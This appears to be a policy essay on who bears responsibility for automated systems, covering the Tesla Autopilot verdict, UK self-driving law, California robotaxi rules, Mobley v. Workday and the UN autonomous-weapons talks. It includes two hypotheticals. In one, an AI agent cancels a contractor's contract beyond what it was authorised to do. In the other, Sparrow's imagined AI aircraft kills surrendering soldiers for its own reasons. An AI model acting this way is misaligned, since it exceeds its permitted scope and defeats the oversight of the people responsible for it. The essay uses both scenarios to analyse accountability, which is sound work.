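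Tesla's own instructions supported the first complaint. Marquette University Law School notes that they warned against using Autopilot anywhere except on divided highways with limited access. A road with a stop sign is not that kind of highway. Like OpenAI's ban on discussing suicide, the warning shows that the company had foreseen the danger. Tesla could also have programmed the car to prevent Autopilot from turning on elsewhere. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

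The plaintiffs' other advantage was that neither victim had been in the car. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. A warning to McGee, like Google's notice to searchers, did nothing to help a bystander protect herself.

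Marketing mattered mainly to punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Bloom had ruled before the trial that the evidence could support a finding of "reckless disregard of human life", according to Fortune. Tesla objected to jurors hearing Musk's public claims about Autopilot, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). That objection seems weak, since Tesla had used those claims to sell the feature.

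### How the jury divided the damages

The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the total compensatory damages as $129 million. Tesla's 33 per cent share of those damages was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

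| | Full award | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0m | $39.5m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70.0m | $46.9m | $23.1m |
| Total | $129.0m | $86.4m | $42.6m |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $242.6 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensatory damages. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla and left Tesla to recover McGee's share from him. The finding that the driver was mostly responsible therefore saved Tesla up to $86.4 million.

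The division of responsibility did not affect the punitive award. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that sides with Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis when the driver was primarily responsible. But the percentages measure each party's responsibility for one crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company could be a minor cause of every accident involving its product and still have been reckless with thousands of customers. The foundation separately denies that Tesla was reckless.

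Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek. After the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial, arguing again that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause. She refused in February 2026, finding the evidence more than sufficient. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

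The Chamber, which has filed a brief supporting Tesla, objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". This worry is reasonable in an industry where safety features spread gradually. If few carmakers limited their systems by location in 2019, that is some evidence that Tesla's choice not to was normal. But common practice is not a complete defence, and Tesla had already worked out which roads were unsuitable.

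Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court multiplies only Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $127.7 million, and the total bill would fall to roughly $170 million. Multiplying the full $129 million would give a limit of $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded and so would change nothing.

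### Britain's user-in-charge

In *Benavides* the jury still treated McGee as the driver and assigned him most of the fault. British law will no longer assume that a person is the driver of a car that can drive itself. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a vehicle that can do this safely and legally. The principles for judging safety must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

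Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A car that travels with nobody able to take the controls also needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey and respond to problems.

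A "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to take the controls while the car drives itself. The UK Parliament made users-in-charge immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, with several exceptions.

Suppose a driver in England engages an authorised motorway feature and starts reading. If the car changes lanes illegally, she has committed no offence. She must still be sober and licensed, because her immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications. When roadworks come up, the car may issue a "transition demand", requiring her to take control within a set period. The period must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. If she hasn't taken control by then, she loses her immunity and can be prosecuted like any other driver.

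But the car must also deal safely with someone who fails to take over. If it breaches that requirement and this causes the offence, the dentist keeps her immunity. The British rule is a sensible answer to the problem Elish described, because it requires the company to plan for a person who doesn't react in time. Uber's design relied on Vasquez to react.

The immunity covers only criminal liability. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car generally has to compensate the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

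The 2024 Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because neither car had an authorised self-driving feature. A company can therefore avoid the new duties by selling a system that always requires supervision, even if its customers don't supervise it. New marketing rules make that strategy less attractive. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a car to British customers as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, but a separate offence covers any business communication likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself.

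Much of the Act is not yet in operation. The government opened a consultation on the safety principles in June 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until the government starts authorising vehicles, nobody can use the immunity.

### A ticket for a car with no driver

California police officers who saw a driverless taxi run a red light had no driver to ticket. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules under a state law, AB 1777. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the rules would "address the gap in how moving violations are handled for autonomous vehicles".

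Since 1 July, an officer in California can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer of the driving technology. The officer may tell the car's remote operator and leave the notice with the registration papers, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to send it in time could have its driverless permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

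The notice carries no fine. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company that runs thousands of cars, though Wheelfront, a car news site, counts the lack of one as a serious weakness. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department can investigate the violation and restrict or revoke the manufacturer's permit if it cannot fix the problem. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can also limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Those penalties could cost a company far more than a ticket if the department is willing to use them.

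This approach also suits the way software fails. A ticket corrects one human driver, but if one robotaxi misreads a type of junction, every car with the same software may misread it too. California's rules do not determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. She would still have to sue, although AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the car had caused the harm autonomously.

### When autonomy varies by task

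Many AI systems have no equivalent of a driver's seat, and the same system may need approval for one task and do the next on its own. Elish cites a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A law that assigned a whole system one level on such a scale would fit most AI systems badly.

The British Act is more flexible. It authorises particular features of a vehicle, and each authorisation specifies the locations and circumstances in which the feature is safe, so the same car can be a self-driving vehicle on the motorway and an ordinary tool on a village street. If a car has several such features, it must be possible to determine which one, if any, is engaged at a given moment.

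Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent that drafts letters to tenants for her approval and pays repair bills of up to £300 without asking her. A similar law could make her responsible for the letters and a designated company responsible for the payments. A regulator could test the payment feature against the work of a careful bookkeeper, and a log would show which feature had been running.

Then the agent finds a cheaper plumber while checking a bill and cancels the existing plumber's contract. Nobody authorised it to do this, and it went from paying bills to managing contractors without any explicit change of mode. A car has a short list of modes, but a general-purpose agent can combine permitted steps into a task that no regulator has assessed. Regulators would also struggle to set a standard for "managing a building" as clear as the one for competent driving, which can draw on the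 highway code.

Human approval could be misleading too. If the manager approves two hundred letters a day after glancing at each, she is supervising the agent about as well as Vasquez supervised the car. A law that assigned liability based only on whether someone was supposed to be watching would make her a moral crumple zone. A better test would be whether she had enough time and information to intervene, similar to the rules on transition demands for drivers. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have had similar trouble defining human control.

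Under the British Act, a person who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, even though the evidence is likely to be in the car's data. For AI agents, it would be fairer to presume that the company was responsible unless it could prove from its logs that a person had made the decision. Companies would then have a reason to separate supervised from unsupervised work clearly, though some might ask for approval constantly, which would make users more likely to approve carelessly.

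The British Act requires a named company with enough money to take responsibility for a vehicle before it goes on the road. A legislature could require the same for an AI agent, even one without clearly separate modes, without first deciding how autonomous it is. The victim would then at least know whom to approach.

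## Hiring software: Mobley v. Workday and the vendor that says it makes no decisions

A rejected job applicant usually knows which employer turned her down, but not whether a person or a program made the choice. If it was a program, the firm that supplied it can argue that it only sold the employer a tool. Derek Mobley sued one such supplier, Workday, in February 2023, and *Mobley v. Workday* has become the main American test of that argument. Connecticut's new rule deals with employers that blame their software, but in this case a software maker is trying to place responsibility on employers. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

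### Two descriptions of one product

Employers use Workday's software to advertise jobs, collect applications and answer applicants. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out Mobley's allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance and IT support. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same job as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

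Mobley alleges that Workday's AI learned from biased data, and that such software can infer an applicant's race or age from details like a college or a graduation year. He also quotes Workday's website, where the company offered to save employers time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Workday described its recruiting software very differently in a March 2025 brief. It wrote that customers buy the software "off the shelf", as they would buy Microsoft Word, and can switch features on or off, or ignore them. It said that customers make the hiring decisions, and denied that the software recommends or screens anyone.

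The brief also describes a feature that could explain the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Without using any AI, a customer can set the software to reject every applicant who is unwilling to relocate, for example, and to send the email immediately. The timing therefore suggests that nobody was reading applications at that hour, but it doesn't show whether the employer's own rule or Workday's AI was responsible.

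Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs now challenge. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the job posting and gives the employer a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports that it has no score. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening, and Fetch brings past applicants to recruiters' attention.

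Workday stresses that customers can still review every application, but they don't have to. A recruiter with 900 applications for one job may well start with those marked "strong" and never reach the rest.

### Whether the law applies to a vendor at all

Mobley sued under three federal laws that prohibit job discrimination on grounds including race, age and disability. The laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. They do not cover a firm that merely sells something to an employer. Workday argued that it was such a firm and that the laws therefore did not apply to it, however its software treated applicants.

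The argument worked at first. Law and the Workplace (2024) reported that the court dismissed the original complaint in January 2024, partly because Mobley had not specified whether the software screened people by the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a combination of the two. After he filed a new version, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him in a brief, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

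Lin ruled on the new version on 12 July 2024. She rejected Mobley's theory that Workday was an employment agency, because the statutes define an agency as a business that procures workers, meaning that it finds them. Mobley had found the openings himself and met Workday's software only when he applied. (Fetch looks closer to finding workers, but the complaint contained no facts about Workday recruiting anyone.)

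Lin accepted Mobley's other theory, that Workday was the employers' agent. Under this theory, a firm can itself be liable for discrimination when it takes over a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Workday objected that the word "agent" in the statutes only makes employers liable for what their agents do. Lin replied that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the statutes' wording contradicted it.

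The legal agent here is the company Workday, not its program. Lin mentioned delegating work to "an automated agent", but she held that "Workday is an agent of its client-employers". Her order is therefore consistent with the no-personhood claim.

Lin's idea of an agent is looser than the Restatement of Agency's, under which an agent acts subject to the principal's control. Mobley had not alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday, and Lin treated this as a reason to let him sue Workday. Suing an employer is enough to make it correct supervisors it closely controls, but it can't so easily correct software it doesn't understand. Lin's approach makes sense as a reading of laws against discrimination, though Workday may be able to use the mismatch with the Restatement on appeal.

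At a hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the law did not apply to the vendor either, it appeared that nobody would be liable. The vendor in this example is plainly at fault, and only a narrow reading of "employer" would protect it, so this is not a case of Matthias's responsibility gap.

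Employers remain liable under her approach. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that lawyers and the EEOC expect employers to check their vendors' software for bias. Mobley's theory lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its software to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. These allege that a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Such claims largely avoid the problem of intent that Ayres and Balkin raised, but Mobley still has to identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

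### Carrying out criteria or taking part in the decision

Lin distinguished Workday from software vendors that are not employers' agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's software did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way" and took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

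Lin rejected a different distinction, between software and human decision-makers, which she thought "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". In an earlier case, a company that ran an employer's retirement plan used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court held the company liable because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits, and did not consider how the company did the calculations. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

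Suppose a chain of garden centres uses software to help it hire a buyer. If the chain tells the software to reject anyone without a driving licence, the software applies the chain's criterion, and the chain would be responsible if that rule unfairly excluded some disabled people. If the software instead rates each résumé and a recruiter uses the ratings to choose whom to interview, the software takes part in the decision.

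The chain might also tell the software to reject everyone with a "low" rating. Workday could say that this, too, is the customer's rule, but the chain has not chosen which applicants are rated "low". Similarly, a manager who tells an assistant to throw out the weak applications has not chosen which ones are weak. Justice Barrett made a similar distinction about software that removes social media posts.

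Skills matching is a harder case because the employer supplies the list of skills in the job posting. If the software only checks whether the same words appear in the résumé, it is close to a spreadsheet. If it decides whether fifteen years of running a shop counts as "purchasing experience", it is making a judgement the employer would otherwise have made. Lawyers need evidence about how the matching works to settle this, and calling the product a tool doesn't provide it.

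### The age claim and the 1.1 billion applications

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued on 16 May, let Mobley notify other applicants that they could join his age claim. In this kind of collective action, people in a similar position take part only if they sign up. The standard at this stage is low, and Mobley needed only plausible allegations that the same policy had affected them all.

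The group consists of people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition, this happened if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant.

Workday replied that the group had no members because Workday does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that the company's website had advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She added that even if the software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation, a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation. She left open whether a "good" rating could also count as one.

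Workday also replied that employers decide whether to use the AI features at all. Lin answered that her definition already excluded anyone whose employer had left those features off. It also excluded people screened only by criteria the employer had chosen. But she said Workday could later present evidence that its system did not work uniformly, or that it merely carried out employers' preferences.

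Workday had warned that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and that notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin observed that this rough estimate ignored the limits in her definition. The figure counts applications, many presumably from the same people, and does not measure how many the AI marked down. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR Radio. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 15,000 joined.

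Members can seek an order stopping the practice without showing that they would have been hired. Lin reasoned that the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications could still affect whether an applicant receives damages.

### California law and the vendor's own conduct

The plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's employment discrimination law. In March 2026 Lin found that they had not adequately connected the state claims to California. Some commentators treated the order as important, but the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up its significance as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Three weeks after the order, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to allege that Workday designs and controls its software from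 its California headquarters.

Lin found that sufficient and allowed the state claims on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday wanted its liability as an agent to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities the law regulates. The plaintiffs therefore don't first have to prove that an employer such as Hewlett Packard discriminated against them. They still have to prove that Workday took part in hiring on employers' behalf, so the ruling doesn't remove Workday's main factual defence.

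Lin also kept a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who alleges that hiring software can use medical leave or similar patterns in a work history as a sign of illness. Insurance Journal gives gaps in employment as an example. In a statement quoted by Sellers, Workday responded to the ruling by saying its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That doesn't answer Hughes's claim, because a program can treat a two-year gap as a fact about someone's career and still disadvantage people who have had cancer. Workday also said it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and the results of those tests would be more useful evidence than a list of what the software looks at.

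The age claim has a separate legal weakness. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, citing decisions from two federal appeals courts. Lin disagrees with them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday, the federal age claim will fail even if the software is biased and Workday is an agent.

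Applicants may also get less help from the federal government than Mobley did in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### "None of the decisions they challenge"

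By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking permission to bring a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The proposed classes would cover race, sex, age and disability. A class action can include people who have never signed up, so it could be far larger than the existing collective.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective too. According to Bot Mutiny, which read both filings, the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each one switches on and configures the features, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court would therefore have to examine each job separately to determine whether the company had acted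 as an agent.

This is Workday's best argument, because Lin's theory depends on delegation. An employer that leaves the features off has delegated nothing to Workday's AI. The same may be true of one that turns them on but never looks at the results. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective.

The plaintiffs answer that one recommendation system affected them all, however much weight each employer gave it, and Lin accepted this for the preliminary stage. The argument is persuasive where recruiters used the ratings and weak where they ignored them. But being able to switch a feature on or off gives a customer only limited control. A customer that turns on Candidate Skills Match gets ratings without choosing, or necessarily knowing, how the software will rate a 58-year-old with an unusual career.

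Workday also compares the plaintiffs' outcomes at different employers. Their declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Suppose 500 people over forty and 500 younger people apply to a firm that interviews 50 of them. With the feature off, it interviews 25 from each group; with the feature on, 15 older applicants and 35 younger ones. A younger applicant is then more than twice as likely as an older one to get an interview, but the share of older applicants who get nothing has risen only from 95 to 97 per cent, so their accounts would be much the same in both cases.

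The plaintiffs need to compare older and younger applicants to detect such a disparity, and they may struggle to do so. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. But Mobley and Hughes both testified that they sometimes left dates off their applications, Mobley because employers might use them to work out his age. The applicants most worried about age bias may therefore be the hardest to identify from graduation years.

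Some of the missing evidence is on Workday's own systems. The company acknowledged in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, look up an applicant's score. Its contracts also let it access applicants' data under a court order. But the plaintiffs have had time to demand these records, and they carry the burden of proof.

If Workday succeeds in breaking up the collective, its members will have to sue separately. Under the user-responsibility claim, each would sue the employer that rejected her, but that employer might have had too few applicants to reveal a pattern. Lin found Mobley's complaint plausible largely because he described more than 100 rejections across many industries, with Workday as the "common denominator", whereas each of those employers would have seen only one unsuccessful applicant.

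Lin is due to hear both of Workday's November filings on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) also gives this date. She will decide who can sue together. Even if Workday wins, Mobley can continue with his own claims.

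## Autonomous weapons talks: machines cannot be accountable, so who is?

The states taking part in the international talks on autonomous weapons agreed years ago that only people and states can be held accountable for what a weapon does, and no government proposes to blame the machine. The states disagree about whether this makes new rules unnecessary or is a reason to adopt them.

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Such weapons are, roughly, those that find and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

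Both the group and the convention decide by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision. Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that a single great power can do this. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats could therefore work on a text for three years without deciding whether it would be binding.

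The United States defends the consensus rule, warning that talks without it could produce several conflicting sets of rules. It has a point, since a weapons treaty does little if the main producers stay out, but the rule also lets any one of them block the treaty.

In 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles. The first is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. The second is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A later principle is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology (describe it as if it were human).

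Like the British rules for robots, these principles make the no-personhood claim. The warning about anthropomorphism is useful against an army that says its drone "decided" to attack a village. But the warning is hard to follow, because people need a verb for what the drone did when no person chose the village. Most governments, including the American one, have settled on "select".

### The American argument

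The United States has explained its legal position at length, first in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) and later in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. International humanitarian law has three main rules about attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters and their equipment. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

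In its submission, the United States argues that these rules bind the people and states that use a machine, so the common question of whether the machine could follow them is mistaken. A weapon may determine a fact, such as whether an object matches a target, but the law does not require it to make legal judgements. A "smart" weapon, like a "dumb" one, therefore cannot break the law.

In a 2017 paper quoted in the submission, American officials compared the software in a weapon to rocket fuel. They wrote that the law of war governs only how people use a rocket's power, whether it burns solid or liquid fuel. In their view, the sophistication of a weapon's algorithm matters just as little. This is the neutrality claim applied to weapons, and it is sensible in that a rule about a particular type of algorithm could soon be out of date.

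But the comparison with fuel is weaker than it seems. A commander can usually predict where a rocket will land without knowing what it burns. How well she can predict what an autonomous weapon will attack may depend heavily on whether its software follows fixed rules, learned from examples, or is still learning. The United States could reply that only the weapon's performance matters, not the method behind it. That is true in principle, but testers need to know something about the method to judge whether past performance is a guide to future performance.

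The same submission calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons" because users can rely on them to select and engage targets. This does not contradict the rocket-fuel argument, since the difference is in what people delegate to the weapon, but it rules out the simplest version of the tool claim, that an autonomous weapon is a weapon like any other. The United States accepts that IHL applies differently when operators rely on a machine in this way, and that engineers may have to consider the law when writing the software.

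The American government also does not assume that these weapons always do what their operators want. The Defense Department uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Its policy on autonomous weapons is partly meant to make such events rarer and less harmful. The control claim therefore describes a goal that American engineers have not yet reached.

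American officials avoid the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, and speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They argue that one can exist without the other. An operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, an Air Force system takes control from the pilot to do what the pilot wants.

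This is a good objection to any rule that only requires a person to press a button. It also applies to the property manager who approves two hundred letters a day. But "appropriate" is vague. The United States says that it can sometimes mean less human involvement, and that this will probably become more common as the technology improves. An investigator would struggle to show that a commander had exercised an inappropriate level of judgement.

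The United States also argues on humanitarian grounds that new bans could keep armies using older weapons that kill more civilians. Its main examples are systems such as the Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. These systems show that autonomy can work well when nearly everything that looks like a target is one, but they are much less informative about a drone hunting for trucks on a road that farmers also use.

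### The same premise and the opposite conclusion

Russia also holds that existing law is enough. A United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the Russian delegate telling a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The delegate called human control an important means of complying with IHL but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods" themselves. A requirement of human control rules out very little if each state can define control as it likes.

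Campaigners start from the same principle as the United States and Russia. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft text's recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines, and argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapons. The UN General Assembly has similarly stressed that humans must have a role in the use of force "to ensure responsibility and accountability".

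The dispute is over whether responsibility requires control. Matthias assumed that it does when he described the responsibility gap. Stop Killer Robots assumes the same, and concludes that the law must guarantee control because otherwise nobody could fairly be blamed. The United States could answer that a commander who exercises good judgement before launching a weapon has acted responsibly, even if she controls nothing afterwards. Its own writing on judgement suggests this answer.

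Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described the divide in a Reuters interview carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Some states think new rules must close gaps in accountability because IHL places its obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The United States uses the same point to argue that the law is complete.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, wants a binding treaty with specific limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It is illegal to attack a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine could attack people without a serious risk of breaking this rule. It also fears that police forces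 and criminals would acquire the weapons.

Its other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays military, but a civilian bus that is a legitimate target while it carries troops may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon reaches it.

Both limits would protect civilians and make accountability easier, because a commander can predict much more about a search for warships than about a search for fighters in a town. They would also put armies at a disadvantage in some situations. For instance, a base could not use a fully autonomous gun against attacking infantry, even if its human defenders were losing.

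Support for a treaty has grown. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 countries held that position a year later. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states by November 2026, but its figure includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

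### A drone and a drilling rig

Suppose an army has armed drones that search for rocket launchers mounted on trucks. Launchers have been firing from a valley, and a commander who does not know exactly where they are sends a drone to search the valley for an hour. Nobody had thought to test the software on well-drilling rigs, and it mistakes a truck carrying one for a launcher because the rig's mast is folded over the cab. The drone destroys the truck and kills four civilians.

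The American commentaries cover this kind of mission. They discuss weapons that attack specific targets the commander "did not know of" when she switched them on, and consider such weapons lawful under certain conditions.

To respect distinction, the commander must intend to attack military objectives, and the weapon must be reliable enough to direct its force at them. She wanted to hit launchers, and the drone had done well in tests. To judge proportionality, she must consider how many civilians are likely to be in the valley and how often the software makes mistakes. Suppose it mistook one civilian truck in 10,000 for a launcher in tests, and about 200 civilian trucks cross the valley in an hour. She would expect 0.02 wrong strikes in that hour, or roughly a 2 per cent chance of one. If the launchers are shelling a city, a court might well find that this risk was not excessive.

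She must also take feasible precautions. The commentaries suggest giving warnings, monitoring the weapon, and using mechanisms that deactivate or destroy it. Suppose the drone shuts down after an hour, and enemy jamming prevents anyone from watching its video.

Two further American conclusions protect her. Decision-makers must be judged on the information they had at the time, and accidental harm to civilians from an equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Neither she nor anyone else knew about the rig. The words "as such" mean there could still be a violation if someone's misconduct led to the malfunction, so an investigator would look next at everyone else involved.

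| Who might be responsible | What would make them responsible under the American account | In this strike |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Relying on the drone in bad faith or without due diligence, or omitting a feasible precaution | No violation |
| Developer or tester | Violating IHL in a decision that IHL governs | Probably no violation |
| Official who approved the drone | The same | Probably no violation |
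| The state | A wrongful act by its armed forces or officials | None, if nobody above committed a violation |

The commentaries are right that designers, developers and officials can be responsible as well as commanders. But each is responsible only for decisions "governed by IHL", and it is far from obvious that this law governs an engineer's choice of test vehicles in peacetime. The families would also have trouble in ordinary courts, because American law excludes claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime. Everyone in the table therefore remains responsible, as the guiding principles require, even though nobody has to answer for the four deaths.

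Small changes in the facts can greatly change who has a good defence. If a tester had reported the problem with drilling rigs and an official had left the report in a drawer, the commander would still have a good defence, but the official and the state would not. If the report had reached her and she had sent the drone anyway, she could hardly claim due diligence. The law also protects rigs better after the first strike, because the army then knows about the accident, and a commander who sends the same software over the same valley a week later is in a much worse legal position.

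If the army plans 500 such flights, each commander accepts a 2 per cent risk of a wrong strike, but the ministry can expect about ten wrong strikes in total. Lawyers assess proportionality attack by attack, so every decision may be lawful even though the ministry could have predicted the total. The same is true of artillery. If the drones replace shelling that would have killed more people, the ministry has a strong defence of its choice, but it still cannot tell the victims' families which person is responsible.

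### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons because nobody could justly be blamed for some of what they would do. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. Its reasons may be that it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that killing them would frighten others.

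Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. They also cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander's orders determine less of the aircraft's behaviour as it makes more choices for itself, so blaming her becomes less fair. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because people would have to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.

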